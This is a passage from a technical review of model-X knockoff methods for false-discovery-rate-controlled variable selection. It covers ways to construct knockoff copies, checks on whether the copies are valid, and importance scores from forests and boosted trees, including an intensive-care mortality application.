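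Strong correlation between features forces $s$ to be small. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are 1.9 and 0.1, so if both features get the same $s$, it can be at most 0.2, twice the smaller eigenvalue. At that maximum, each copy has a correlation of 0.8 with its original. If the outcome depends on the first feature alone, that feature's copy has a correlation with the outcome 80% as large as the original's, whereas it would be zero if the features were independent. Because the original and its copy differ so little, the learner needs a strong signal or many rows to identify the relevant feature.

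No other formula would avoid this. The first feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the second feature, as must the first copy. The first feature and its copy must therefore have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. This correlation can be as low as 0.62 only if $s_2 = 0$, which makes the second copy a duplicate of the second feature and that feature impossible to select.

Choosing $s$ means deciding how much each copy differs from its original, within limits set by $\Sigma$. The *equicorrelated* construction gives every feature the same value, $s_j = \min(2\lambda_{\min}, 1)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. It is quick to compute, but a single pair of nearly identical features lowers $s_j$ for all the others. If we add a third feature to the example, independent of the first two, its copy could be uncorrelated with it, but the equicorrelated construction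 still sets its $s_j$ to 0.2. With thousands of features, $\lambda_{\min}$ is usually tiny, and Candès and colleagues warn that the copies are then almost indistinguishable from the originals.

The alternative is to choose each $s_j$ separately by solving

$$\text{minimize } \sum_j |1 - s_j| \quad \text{subject to } s_j \ge 0 \text{ and } 2\Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s) \text{ having no negative eigenvalue.}$$

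This is a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimization problem with a constraint on eigenvalues. In the three-feature example, its solution sets the $s_j$ to 0.2, 0.2 and 1. Solving it is too slow for very large $p$, so Candès and colleagues split the features into blocks, solve a small program for each block, and shrink all the $s_j$ by a common factor until the constraint holds for the full matrix. They used this version on the Crohn's disease data.

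Power depends on how hard each column is to reconstruct from the others, as well as on the correlations between originals and copies. In the two-feature example with $s = 0.2$, the four columns satisfy $X_1 + \tilde X_1 = X_2 + \tilde X_2$ exactly, because $s$ is as large as the constraint allows. Any model that uses $X_1$ could use $X_2 + \tilde X_2 - \tilde X_1$ instead and predict equally well, so the learner may spread the credit for $X_1$ over the other three columns. Some newer Gaussian constructions therefore choose $s$ to make each column hard to reconstruct from the rest. *PLSKO* (Yang, Menkhorst and colleagues, 2025) included one of these constructions in its comparison of generators.

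### Drawing the copies one at a time

Candès and colleagues also describe a method that works for any feature distribution, called *sequential conditional independent pairs*. It makes the copies one at a time, drawing $\tilde X_j$ from the distribution of $X_j$ given all the other original features and the copies made so far. With three features, the first copy comes from the distribution of $X_1$ given $X_2$ and $X_3$, the second from that of $X_2$ given $X_1$, $X_3$ and $\tilde X_1$, and the third from that of $X_3$ given $X_1$, $X_2$, $\tilde X_1$ and $\tilde X_2$.

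At each step, the original feature and its new copy are independent draws from the same distribution, given the other features and the copies made so far, so swapping them leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Later steps preserve this symmetry because they use a joint distribution in which the pair is already interchangeable. The procedure can copy the features in any order, and the order can differ from row to row.

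To make knockoffs, it is not enough to skip the sequence and draw each copy separately from the distribution of its feature given the other originals. The conditional randomization test does this for one feature at a time, but *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) points out that the swap condition for knockoffs applies to all the originals and copies jointly. The two-feature example shows the problem, and the table gives the correlations that four ways of making copies produce.

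| Method | $\tilde X_1$ with $X_1$ | $\tilde X_2$ with $X_2$ | $\tilde X_1$ with $X_2$ | $\tilde X_1$ with $\tilde X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the swap condition | any | any | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gaussian formula, $s = 0.2$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sequential | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Each copy separately | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Shuffled rows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Drawing the copies separately leaves them too weakly correlated with each other. Drawing them one after another is valid, but the second copy is closer to its original than it would be under the Gaussian formula, because it has to fit both $X_1$ and $\tilde X_1$.

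For most distributions the recipe is also hard to carry out, because each step needs a new conditional distribution that involves all the earlier copies. Candès and colleagues left this problem to later research and used approximate copies instead.

### Matching means and covariances only

*Second-order* copies are an approximation that requires the two sides of the swap condition to match only in their means and covariances. In practice, the analyst estimates $\Sigma$ and applies the Gaussian formula whatever the features' distribution. For Gaussian features, the only error comes from estimating $\Sigma$. The approximation is still in common use. For example, *Model Selection for SLOPE Models* (2026), a paper on penalized regression, uses it.

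The approximation loses any dependence that correlations do not capture. *Deep Knockoffs* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2018) reports two cases where this breaks FDR control. Both had 200 observations, 100 features (30 relevant) and a target FDR of 10%. In the first, the features followed a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution, in which all the values in a row share a random scale, so a row with one extreme value tends to have several. The Gaussian formula cannot reproduce this because it adds the same amount of noise to every row. In the second, 30 randomly chosen features in each row shared one value and the other 70 were zero. Any two features were equal whenever both were nonzero, but their correlation was only about 0.29.

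Some mixtures of groups can cause the same failure. In *Knockoffs for the Mass*, Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) drew 30 features from three Gaussian groups. The features were correlated within each group but almost uncorrelated in the pooled data, so second-order copies treated them as almost independent. Ten features were relevant, ten were null but correlated with the relevant ones, and ten were independent nulls. At a target level of 20%, the FDR over 40 repetitions was 56%. The correlated nulls had high importance scores because of the relevant features, while their copies, which lacked those correlations, scored close to zero. Romano and colleagues found that second-order copies did control the FDR in another mixture of three Gaussian groups. Those groups all had the same mean and the same pattern of positive correlations, so the pooled covariance still described the dependence fairly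 well.

### Modelling hidden variables

Gimenez and colleagues fixed their example by fitting a mixture model with three groups. To copy a row, the sampler computes the probability that the row belongs to each group, draws a group at random with those probabilities, and applies the Gaussian formula with that group's mean and covariance. With these copies, the FDR fell to 18%.

This is a special case of a more general sampler for *Bayesian networks*, which model how each variable depends on a few others. The sampler draws values for the hidden variables given the observed row, then copies each variable in turn, using only the variables that directly matter for it. Finally, it discards the copies of the hidden variables. An earlier method for hidden Markov models, the usual models of genetic variation along a chromosome, is another special case. These copies are exact if the model is right,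 so any error comes from the model. The analyst chooses the model's structure and estimates its parameters by maximum likelihood or a similar criterion. On three real data sets, a standard criterion for model size gave 9, 15 and 25 groups.

*Auto-Encoding Knockoff Generator for FDR Controlled Variable Selection* (Liu and Zheng, 2018) uses a variational autoencoder to learn the hidden variables. An encoder network maps a row of features to a distribution over hidden variables, and a decoder network maps hidden variables back to features. The usual training criterion rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the hidden variables close to a simple distribution. To make a knockoff of a row, the generator draws hidden variables from the encoder's distribution for that row and passes them through the decoder.

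Liu and Zheng proved that such copies are exact when the features are independent given the hidden variables and both networks represent the true conditional distributions. The original row and its copy are then independent draws given the same hidden variables, and the features within each draw are also independent, so swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

They also bounded the FDR for imperfect networks. If the logarithms of the learned densities are off by at most $a$ everywhere, the FDR is at most $q \exp(8na^2 + 8a\sqrt{n \log p})$. With 200 rows and 100 features, an error of 0.1% multiplies the bound by 1.28, and an error of 1% multiplies it by 13, which makes it useless. No one can verify such accuracy for a neural network, so the simulations are stronger evidence. In simulations with 200 rows and 100 non-Gaussian features, the autoencoder copies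 controlled the FDR and had more power than second-order copies.

In the common implementation, the decoder outputs its best guess for each feature without adding noise. Real features usually vary in ways the hidden variables don't explain, and the copies lack this variation. Ge and Lu (2025), in *DiffKnock*, criticize autoencoder copies as too smooth for a related reason.

### Training a network on the swap condition itself

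The autoencoder method learns the feature distribution, then uses a theorem to generate copies from it. Romano and colleagues instead trained a network, *Deep Knockoffs*, to satisfy the swap condition directly. The network takes a row of features and a vector of random noise, and outputs a copy of the row. Its training loss has three parts.

The main part of the loss measures how far the copies are from satisfying the swap condition. It uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares two sets of rows by their average similarity within and between the sets, and is zero only if both come from the same distribution. At each training step, the program splits the rows into two halves and makes copies for both. It compares the unswapped first half with two versions of the second half, one with all original-copy pairs swapped and one with a random subset swapped. Romano and colleagues proved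 that the expected value of this part of the loss is never negative and is zero exactly when the copies are valid.

The second part penalizes differences in means and covariances. The first part already covers these, but penalizing them separately speeds up training. The third part pushes the correlation between each feature and its copy toward the value that the semidefinite program would choose. Without this part, the network could satisfy the swap condition by returning its input.

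The theorem describes the expected loss, but training minimizes an estimate of it from a finite number of rows, and the loss may still be well above zero when training stops. Romano and colleagues trained on 10,000 rows of 100 features for 100,000 steps, then selected features on 150 or 200 new rows. Deep Knockoffs did about as well as second-order copies on Gaussian features, simulated genetic variants and the Gaussian mixture they tested. It also controlled the FDR on the two distributions where second-order copies failed, although its copies were visibly inexact on the one with repeated values. So Deep Knockoffs has an advantage when the features are far from Gaussian and there are many rows without outcomes to train on.

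KnockoffGAN, which Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar proposed at about the same time, also aims to satisfy the swap condition, but it uses a second network instead of a fixed measure of discrepancy. One network generates the copies. The other, the discriminator, receives rows in which some variables have been swapped with their copies and predicts which ones. The generator improves until the discriminator does no better than chance. Further networks stabilize the training and keep the copies different from the originals. If the discriminator is weak or badly trained, it can do no better than chance even when the copies are invalid. Romano and colleagues expected their own method to need less tuning because KnockoffGAN trains four interacting networks at once, but they did not compare the two.

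### Regression and permuted residuals

Neural generators need far more rows than many biological studies have. PLSKO, by Yang and colleagues, is designed for data with hundreds or thousands of features and perhaps 70 patients. It follows the sequential procedure but replaces each conditional distribution with a regression.

For feature $j$, the program first picks its neighbours, by default the features most correlated with it. It then predicts $X_j$ from the neighbours and their existing copies, using *partial least squares*, a form of linear regression that compresses the predictors into a few combinations related to $X_j$. To make the copy, the program shuffles the residuals across rows and adds them to the predicted values. The residuals come from the data, so the method needs no Gaussian assumption.

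The method assumes that features outside the neighbourhood add no information about a feature once its neighbours are known. Shuffling the residuals also assumes that their spread does not depend on the predictors, so the copies would be only approximate for data like the heavy-tailed example above. A stricter definition of neighbours, or fewer combinations, removes more of the dependence and makes the copies differ more from the originals. This raises power but can raise the FDR. Yang and colleagues found that the neighbour threshold is crucial for FDR control, and they provide a function to tune it.

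One test used 500 features. Half came from a model with a few shared factors, and the other half were the squares of those features. A feature and its square can be uncorrelated even though the feature determines the square, so this is a hard case for generators that use only correlations. At a target FDR of 5%, PLSKO was the only generator that both controlled the FDR and kept reasonable power. On simpler Gaussian data, most generators controlled the FDR.

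### Diffusion copies and the missing link to the row

DiffKnock, by Ge and Lu, uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The network learns to remove noise that the program has added to rows of data. To generate a new row, the program starts from random noise and lets the network remove noise in many small steps. It then adjusts each column of the copy so that its values have the same distribution as those in the original column.

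The generator starts from independent noise and never uses the row it is supposed to copy, a problem that a better network would not solve. Even a perfect diffusion model would produce new rows that are independent of the observed ones, and Romano and colleagues had already pointed out that such rows are not valid copies. A valid copy must have the same correlations with the other original features as its own original has, but these copies have zero correlation with all of them. In the two-feature example, they have the correlations in the last line of the table, just like shuffled rows, which fail to control the FDR when features are correlated.

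Exchangeability is the usual name for the swap condition. Ge and Lu's proof that it holds approximately shows only that each copied column, taken alone, has the same distribution as its original. They acknowledge that this does not correct errors in the joint distribution, and they expect those errors to inflate the FDR only mildly, if at all.

In DiffKnock's simulations, with 1,000 rows and 50 correlated features, 5 of them relevant, the FDR mostly stayed below the 20% target, though it reached 30% in places with one of the two neural network scores. With so many rows per feature, a network trained on all the features may give most of the credit to the relevant ones, so the correlated null features would score little higher than their copies. That would explain the good results but would not make the copies valid. The same mismatch could also explain some of DiffKnock's power advantage over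 an autoencoder method, since copies generated without using the observed row are as different from their originals as possible. A diffusion model that took the observed row as an input could avoid the problem.

### When the feature distribution is wrong

Outside of designed experiments, analysts nearly always estimate the feature distribution. In 2018 the evidence that this was safe came from simulations. Candès and colleagues simulated 800 observations of 1,500 Gaussian features, 50 of them relevant to a yes-or-no outcome, with a target FDR of 10%. They made copies using the true covariance matrix and then increasingly bad estimates of it, ending with the raw sample covariance. The FDR never exceeded 10%. A *graphical lasso* estimate, which assumes that most pairs of features are unrelated given the rest, was off by nearly 50% but gave almost the same power and FDR as the true matrix. When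 the estimate was off by nearly 100%, the method lost only about 20% of its power. With the raw sample covariance it had no power, because the formula returns exact duplicates when there are more features than observations.

They also used real genetic data with simulated outcomes, varying a setting of the covariance estimator from a tenth to ten times its intended value. The average correlation changed by a factor of about 13, but the FDR stayed near or below the target.

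Most of the errors in the first simulation came from estimates that overfit the sample. Such an estimate overstates the dependence between features, so each copy stays too close to its original and the method becomes conservative. An estimate that misses real dependence is more dangerous, because it makes copies that are too independent of the other features. Correlated null features then score higher than their copies, as they did in Gimenez and colleagues' mixture. Yang and colleagues describe both errors in biological data, where sample covariances overfit and reduce power, while a regression-based generator that underfits with few samples inflates the FDR.

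*Robust inference with knockoffs* made the size of the danger precise. For feature $j$, write $P_j$ for its true distribution given the other features and $Q_j$ for the estimate that the copies use. The *observed divergence* is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j = \sum_{i=1}^n \log \frac{P_j(X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})\; Q_j(\tilde X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})}{Q_j(X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})\; P_j(\tilde X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})},$$

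where $i$ runs over the rows. If $Q_j = P_j$, every term is zero. Otherwise, the number measures how strongly the data show which column of the pair is the original. The main theorem for knockoff+ is that

$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \min_{\varepsilon \ge 0} \left\{ q\, e^{\varepsilon} + \Pr\left(\max_{j \text{ null}} \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j > \varepsilon\right) \right\}.$$

With exact copies, a null feature's $W$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the observed divergence is at most $\varepsilon$, the odds of a positive sign are at most $e^\varepsilon$ to 1, and the FDR can rise by up to the same factor. At $q = 0.1$ and a divergence of 0.4, the bound on the FDR is about 15%. The bound holds for any learner and any relationship between features and outcome.

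Because the divergence adds up over rows, larger data sets need more accurate estimates. In the two-feature example, the true prediction of $X_1$ from $X_2$ is $0.9X_2$. Suppose the analyst uses $0.89X_2$ instead, with the correct amount of noise, to draw the first copy. With 100 rows, the observed divergence averages 0.05 and almost never exceeds 1. With 1,000 rows, it averages 0.53 and exceeds 1 in about a third of data sets, where the bound allows an FDR of nearly three times the target.

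The bound describes the worst case. The FDR may be much lower in practice, because an ordinary learner is not built to exploit the small differences between originals and copies that the bound measures. Barber, Candès and Samworth also proved that a much tighter bound is impossible in general, because some scores do exploit those differences. Their theorem assumes that the estimate $Q_j$ does not depend on the data under analysis. It therefore covers a distribution estimated from separate rows without outcomes, such as public genetic data, but not the common practice of estimating the covariance from the same table. The 2018 simulations, which estimated it this way, support the practice only for the distributions tested.

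*ARK* (2023) instead compares the approximate copies with exact copies that are close to them in value. If such exact copies exist, the scores computed from the two sets are also close, even when a statistical test could tell the sets apart. This fits the experience that the method often works with fairly crude copies.

Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2025) later found, in *When Knockoffs fail*, that copies from the usual generators can violate the swap condition badly enough to greatly inflate false positives. They restored control, in simulations and in tests based on brain-imaging data, by building copies that predict each feature from all the others, an approach similar to PLSKO's.

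### Checks an analyst can run

Nobody can confirm from a finite sample that the swap condition holds exactly, and Blain and colleagues note that the condition is hard to test in practice. But several checks can reveal bad copies before the analyst looks at the outcome.

The simplest check is to compare correlations. The correlations among the copies should match those among the originals, and so should the correlations between each copy and the other originals. Copies made by shuffling rows pass the first comparison but fail the second. The analyst should also check the correlation between each feature and its own copy. If most of these are near 1, the filter will select little with any learner, even if the copies are valid.

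To detect errors beyond those in correlations, Romano and colleagues make copies for rows that the generator has not seen, divide the rows into two groups, and swap variables with their copies in one group. If the copies are valid, the two groups have the same distribution. They compare the groups in four ways, using covariances, the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure based on distances between rows, and nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar other row for each row and records whether both come from the same group. With valid copies this happens about half the time, and a larger share shows that swapping has changed the distribution. Blain and colleagues train a classifier to tell swapped rows from unswapped ones. If it does better than guessing, the copies are faulty.

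If the copies are independent of the originals, as with shuffled rows or DiffKnock, swapping all the pairs at once leaves the distribution unchanged, so a test based on a full swap cannot detect that correlations between copies and originals are missing. Swapping a random half of the pairs exposes the fault, because it puts copies next to originals with which they should be correlated. Ge and Lu define their measure of error with a full swap and estimate it from single columns, so it cannot detect this fault either. They do recommend checking swap invariance in general and repeating the analysis under different generator settings.

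These tests can reject rough copies that would still control the FDR, and with few rows they can miss small errors. A more direct check keeps the real features and simulates the outcome from an invented rule that depends on a chosen set of them. The analyst then runs the whole procedure with the same generator and learner and calculates the share of selections that are false. Averaging this share over many repetitions estimates the FDR for those features and that rule. Candès and colleagues did this with their genetic data, using ten logistic models with 60 relevant variants each and dividing 13,708 people into ten separate groups for each model. The FDR stayed under control across a wide range of signal strengths.

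The result depends on the invented rule. Copies that miss dependence between features do the most harm when null features are strongly correlated with relevant ones, so a rule that picks relevant features at random may rarely produce the worst case. A better test includes rules whose relevant features come from the most correlated parts of the data, and makes the signals strong so that null features that pick them up through correlation have a real chance of being selected.

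## Importance scores from random forests and boosted trees

If the knockoff copies are valid, the filter limits false discoveries whichever importance score the analyst uses. But the score affects how many relevant features the filter finds, and on the same data the filter can select many features with one score and none with another.

### Combining a feature's score with its copy's

The two usual ways of combining the scores into $W_j$, the difference and the signed maximum, can rank features in opposite orders. Suppose one feature scores 10 and its copy 9, while another scores 3 and its copy 0. The difference gives them $W$ values of 1 and 3, and the signed maximum gives them 10 and 3.

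The ranking by $|W|$ matters because each copy that wins with a large $|W|$ raises the number of originals that must win before knockoff+ can select any. At $q = 0.1$, that number is 10 if no copy has won, 20 if one has, and 30 if two have. A feature that almost ties with its copy gets a negative sign nearly as often as a positive one, so it should not rank near the top even if it predicts the outcome well, but the signed maximum puts it there.

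Spector and Fithian (2024), in *Asymptotically Optimal Knockoff Statistics via the Masked Likelihood Ratio*, argue that the popular lasso statistics often have a large $|W|$ when the sign of $W$ is almost random. This can happen when a strong feature is nearly identical to its knockoff copy, because the lasso tends to give most of the weight to one of the two. They conclude that $W$ should measure how well the data distinguish a feature from its copy, rather than how well the feature predicts the response.

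### The masked likelihood ratio

Spector and Fithian make this precise by describing the knockoff filter as a guessing game. The analyst sees the *masked data* $D$, which consist of the outcome and both columns of every pair, without labels showing which column is the original. The analyst guesses the original in each pair and orders the guesses from most to least promising. If roughly $k$ of the first $(1+q)k$ guesses are right, the analyst can make $k$ discoveries. At $q = 0.1$, 100 discoveries require about 100 right guesses among the first 110.

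The best strategy is to guess the more probable column in each pair and to order the guesses by their probability of being right. Computing these probabilities takes a model of how the outcome depends on the features, with a prior distribution for whatever the analyst does not know. The *masked likelihood ratio* statistic is

$$W_j = \log \frac{P(X_j \text{ is the original} \mid D)}{P(\tilde X_j \text{ is the original} \mid D)}.$$

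$W_j$ is 2.2 if the model gives a probability of 90% to the true original, 0.2 if it gives 55%, and −2.2 if it gives 90% to the copy. When a feature and its copy are nearly identical, the odds are close to 1, so $W_j$ is close to zero and a wrong sign does little harm. The statistic has the flip-sign property because swapping a feature with its copy leaves the masked data unchanged. An earlier likelihood ratio that did not mask the data lacks this property, and Spector and Fithian note that it has no proof of FDR control.

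Under their main theorem, if the analyst's model holds, no other valid statistic yields more discoveries on average, except by a number that becomes negligible relative to the number of relevant features as the problem grows. The theorem assumes that the signs of the statistics depend on one another only locally, which an analyst can check because the condition involves no unknown quantities. The optimality holds on average over data sets drawn from the analyst's model, so a poor model can reduce power, though it does not affect FDR control.

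The default model treats the outcome as a sum of smooth curves, one per feature, most of them flat. In simulations with strongly nonlinear outcomes, this version found more features than statistics from random forests and neural networks did. Spector and Fithian also repeated three published knockoff analyses, on HIV drug resistance, financial factors and gene expression, and made one to ten times as many discoveries as the originals. Nonlinearity alone is therefore a weak reason to use a forest. A forest or a network does have an advantage when features affect the outcome only in combination, like the two coins whose sides jointly determine the outcome, because a sum of separate curves cannot represent such an effect.

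### Choosing a learner and scoring any predictor

An analyst can choose between a lasso and a forest by their cross-validated errors on the augmented data, but these errors are only a rough guide to power. A forest that splits on a feature's knockoff copy almost as often as on the original can predict nearly as well as one that ignores the copy, yet its $W$ values will be much smaller. The comparison is most useful when the learners differ a lot, for instance when the outcome depends on the square of a feature and a linear model captures almost none of the signal.

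Gimenez and colleagues argued that most knockoff statistics were too restrictive for many prediction tasks because they required a lasso or a similar linear model. They compared several statistics for nonlinear learners and developed a new one, Swap Integral, which had significantly better power than the others. Swap-based statistics use the trained model only to make predictions, so they work with any kind of model, including those with no natural importance score.

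In a simple example of such a statistic, the analyst puts the copy's values in both the feature's column and the copy's column and measures the prediction error, then puts the original's values in both columns and measures it again. The first error minus the second is a valid $W_j$, positive when the original's values predict better. Swapping the two columns and recording the rise in error can give $W_j$ a size but no sign, because the rise is the same whichever column is the original.

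This method takes two rounds of prediction per feature and no retraining. The predictor must be trained on the augmented data, because one trained on the originals alone fits some of their noise and will usually do worse on the training rows with any copy, even the copy of a null feature. A drawback is that the predictor has to handle rows in which a feature and its copy are identical, which may never have appeared in the training data.

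### A forest on augmented data

Gini importance adds up what each split achieves. Let $\varphi(v)$ be the impurity of the rows in node $v$ of a tree. For a numeric outcome this is the variance, and for a yes-or-no outcome it is $2p_0p_1$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the two classes. A split into a left part $v_L$ and a right part $v_R$ reduces the impurity by

$$\Delta(v) = \varphi(v) - \frac{|v_L|}{|v|}\varphi(v_L) - \frac{|v_R|}{|v|}\varphi(v_R).$$

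A node with 100 patients, 50 of them ill, has an impurity of 0.5. A split on blood pressure produces one group of 60 with 45 ill and another of 40 with 5 ill. Their impurities are 0.375 and 0.219, so the split reduces impurity by 0.19 when the groups are weighted by size. The score of a column is the sum of the reductions from its splits, averaged over the trees. Most software also weights each reduction by the share of rows that reach the node. On augmented data, the program computes scores for all $2p$ columns, and $W_j$ is usually the difference between the scores of a feature and its copy.

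Knockoffs correct for a well-known bias in Gini importance, which favors columns with many distinct values because they offer more places to split. This bias made passenger ID look important in Loecher's Titanic example. A valid knockoff copy of the ID column has just as many distinct values, so its importance is equally inflated. But a Gaussian copy of a yes-or-no feature has many possible splits, while the original has only one. The copy therefore tends to score higher than the original, which reduces power but doesn't add false discoveries.

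Doubling the columns also reduces how often a forest can split on each feature. At each split, a forest typically considers a random subset of columns whose size is the square root of the total number. With 500 features, the subset has 22 columns, so each feature is available at 4.4% of splits. With 1,000 columns, the subset has 31, so each feature is available at only 3.1% of splits. A tree grown on 500 rows makes at most 499 splits, so it leaves more than half of the 1,000 columns unused.

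Copies that resemble their originals make the problem worse. When the forest considers 31 of 1,000 columns at a split and the original is among them, its copy is absent 97% of the time. The two therefore rarely compete for the same split, and the copy can be chosen when the original is unavailable. If the features are Gaussian, the outcome is linear, and the copy has a correlation of 0.8 with its original, a split at the middle of the copy removes 64% as much variance as a split at the middle of the original. The copy therefore receives nearly two thirds as much importance as the original, and only the remaining third counts towards $W$.

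In a random forest, a knockoff copy can gain importance at splits where its original is not among the candidate columns. A lasso has less of this problem because it fits all the columns together, and the copy has little left to explain once the original is in the model. In a forest, a larger random subset includes both columns more often. If the forest considers half the columns at each split, the copy is a candidate at about half the splits where the original is. When both are candidates near the top of a tree, where there are many rows, the original usually gives the better split. The analyst can tune the subset size by prediction error on the augmented data.

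Permutation importance measures how much a finished forest's prediction error rises when a feature's values are shuffled, testing each tree on the rows it did not use in training. Shuffling an original feature raises the error less when the trees can still use its knockoff copy, so the original and the copy both get lower scores. Melikechi, Dunson and Miller (2025), in *Nonparametric IPSS*, tried Gini and permutation importance in a different selection method, described below. The method controlled the FDR with both, but it found more of the relevant features with Gini importance. They suggest that permutation importance spreads credit more evenly over the columns, which makes signal harder to tell from noise. Gini importance also takes less computation because it is calculated during training.

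### Tree SHAP

A column's SHAP score is the average absolute size of its share in individual predictions. Let $f(S)$ be the model's expected prediction for a patient when only the columns in $S$ are known. With $m$ columns in total, the share of column $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

which is the average change in the prediction when column $j$ becomes known, over all orders in which the columns could become known. Suppose a model uses only blood pressure and its copy. The expected risk for a patient is 10% when neither is known, 16% when blood pressure is known, 14% when only the copy is known, and 16% when both are. Blood pressure adds 6 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes after the copy, so its share is 4. The copy adds 4 points if it comes first and none otherwise, so its share is 2.

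The number of terms in the sum that defines a SHAP value grows exponentially with the number of columns. Tree SHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute the same value in time proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. Gini importance measures how much a column reduces the error on the training outcomes, whereas SHAP measures how far the column moves the predictions. SHAP's main practical advantage is that it means the same thing for a forest as for any other ensemble of trees.

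### Boosted trees

Boosting also combines many trees, but it grows them one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used boosting programs. XGBoost considers every column at every split by default, so an original and its copy compete directly. Once the early trees have captured the original's effect, the copy has little left to explain. Boosting should therefore separate the two better than a forest does.

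In the first test of the idea, Jiang, Li and Motsinger-Reif (2020), in *Knockoff Boosted Tree for Model-Free Variable Selection*, compared five scores: the number of splits on a column, the same number weighted by the rows involved, the total reduction in loss, tree SHAP, and an older measure of how splits change the expected prediction. They simulated data with 100 rows and 500 features, 20 of them relevant, and set a target FDR of 10%. The choice of score mattered far less than the choice of knockoffs. With knockoffs generated by the usual Gaussian method, the FDR was between 68% and 75% for all five scores, and the power was between 42% and 48%. With knockoffs that stayed very close to the original features, the FDR was at most 14%, but the power never exceeded about 5%.

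Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between power and false discoveries. The way they computed $W$ is a more likely cause than poor copies. They made 1,000 sets of copies, trained a model with each, and subtracted the copies' average score from the original's average score, which breaks the symmetry between a null feature and its copy. Poor copies are probably not the cause, because the features in their simulation were almost uncorrelated and the copies had little dependence to reproduce.

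To see why, suppose that a null column has a one-in-ten chance of looking useful in a given sample, and that it scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With one copy each, 480 null features produce about 43 wins and 43 losses, and the filter uses the losses to estimate how many wins are false. With 1,000 sets of copies, the copies' average score is always about 0.1, but an original that looks useful scores 1 in every run, because its values and the outcome never change. About 48 null features then get a $W$ of 0.9, and the rest get −0.1. The filter selects all 48 because there are no large losses. The problem is harder to see when copies nearly duplicate their originals, because those copies look useful whenever the originals do.

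In *Gradient boosting with knockoff filters*, Mohamed and Lee (2025) used the difference in SHAP scores and got much better results. They simulated 1,000 Gaussian features with weak correlations, ten of them relevant, and ran each setting 100 times with a target FDR of 10%. The table gives the average power with 500 rows, and the FDR in parentheses. They left the lasso out of the nonlinear cases.

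| Outcome | Lasso | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, linear | 100% (9.5%) | 100% (8.1%) | 100% (5.4%) |
| Yes or no, linear | 100% (7.7%) | 93% (7.4%) | 97% (7.3%) |
| Numeric, squared effects | – | 62% (6.6%) | 100% (6.2%) |
| Yes or no, squared and linear effects | – | 65% (14.8%) | 87% (10.9%) |

Given the variation between runs, only XGBoost's 14.8% is clearly above the target, and Mohamed and Lee do not explain it. With 2,000 rows or more, both boosting programs found all ten features in all four settings. In a harder test with three outcome classes and nonlinear effects, XGBoost never found more than about half of the relevant features, even with 5,000 rows, while LightGBM found at least 90% at every number of rows tested.

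Exactly ten features were relevant, and knockoff+ at $q = 0.1$ must select at least ten features or none. An average power of 62% therefore probably means that about six runs in ten found all the relevant features and the others selected nothing. The simulation was also an easy setting for trees, since weakly correlated features allow knockoff copies that differ a lot from their originals.

### Intensive care patients

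In *Knockoff-ML*, Wang, Li and Yang (2025) tested SHAP scores from five tree learners on more realistic data: CatBoost, LightGBM, XGBoost, an older form of gradient boosting, and a random forest. Each feature had five knockoff copies and could be selected only if it scored higher than all five. Using five copies instead of one lowers the shortest possible nonempty list at $q = 0.1$ from ten features to two.

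The simulated data had 10,000 patients and 88 features, with correlations taken from real intensive care records. The outcome depended on four randomly chosen measurements, with linear, quadratic or exponential effects. When a measurement had several columns, such as the minimum, mean and maximum of blood pressure over a day, all of them counted as relevant. Across 100 replicates of each setting, all five learners kept the FDR at or below the target, and power was close to 100% for yes-or-no outcomes.

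For each replicate they also trained new models on only the selected features. They compared yes-or-no predictions by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. With quadratic effects, CatBoost had an AUROC of 0.996 on features selected with knockoffs, and between 0.735 and 0.835 on features selected with the lasso or stepwise regression, which both assume linear effects.

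Results were worse for numeric outcomes. In the linear case, CatBoost explained 89% of the variance with all 88 features and 84% with the selected ones, and its typical prediction error rose from 1.05 to 1.35. Wang and colleagues call the decline negligible, but an error increase of more than a quarter suggests that the lists often missed relevant features.

They then applied the method to 50,591 real patients with a target FDR of 10%, to find which of 88 features matter for death within 7 days, 30 days and a year. The table shows the results for CatBoost, the best predictor of the five, and for the random forest.

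| Death within | Learner | Features selected | AUROC, all 88 features | AUROC, selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | CatBoost | 19 | 0.921 | 0.899 |
| 7 days | Random forest | 17 | 0.902 | 0.880 |
| 30 days | CatBoost | 22 | 0.904 | 0.882 |
| 30 days | Random forest | 21 | 0.888 | 0.871 |
| 1 year | CatBoost | 21 | 0.874 | 0.842 |
| 1 year | Random forest | 24 | 0.861 | 0.847 |

Models using a quarter of the features kept most of the accuracy and were far more accurate than the standard severity scores used in intensive care. Dropping the other features caused a small but real loss, since CatBoost's confidence intervals with and without them do not overlap for any outcome. If the lists had contained every relevant feature, the others could not have improved the predictions, so the selection missed some and did not have full power. The missed features probably include the minimum,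 mean and maximum of the same measurement, which are so similar that their knockoff copies must also be very close to them.

Stepwise regression and the lasso selected 55 to 84 features, and models trained on those lists predicted better than models trained on the shorter knockoff lists. When Wang and colleagues cut the longer lists to the same length, models trained on the knockoff lists mostly predicted better at 7 and 30 days and about equally well at one year. The knockoff list's advantage is that it limits false discoveries, but an analyst who only wants accurate predictions has little reason to prefer it.

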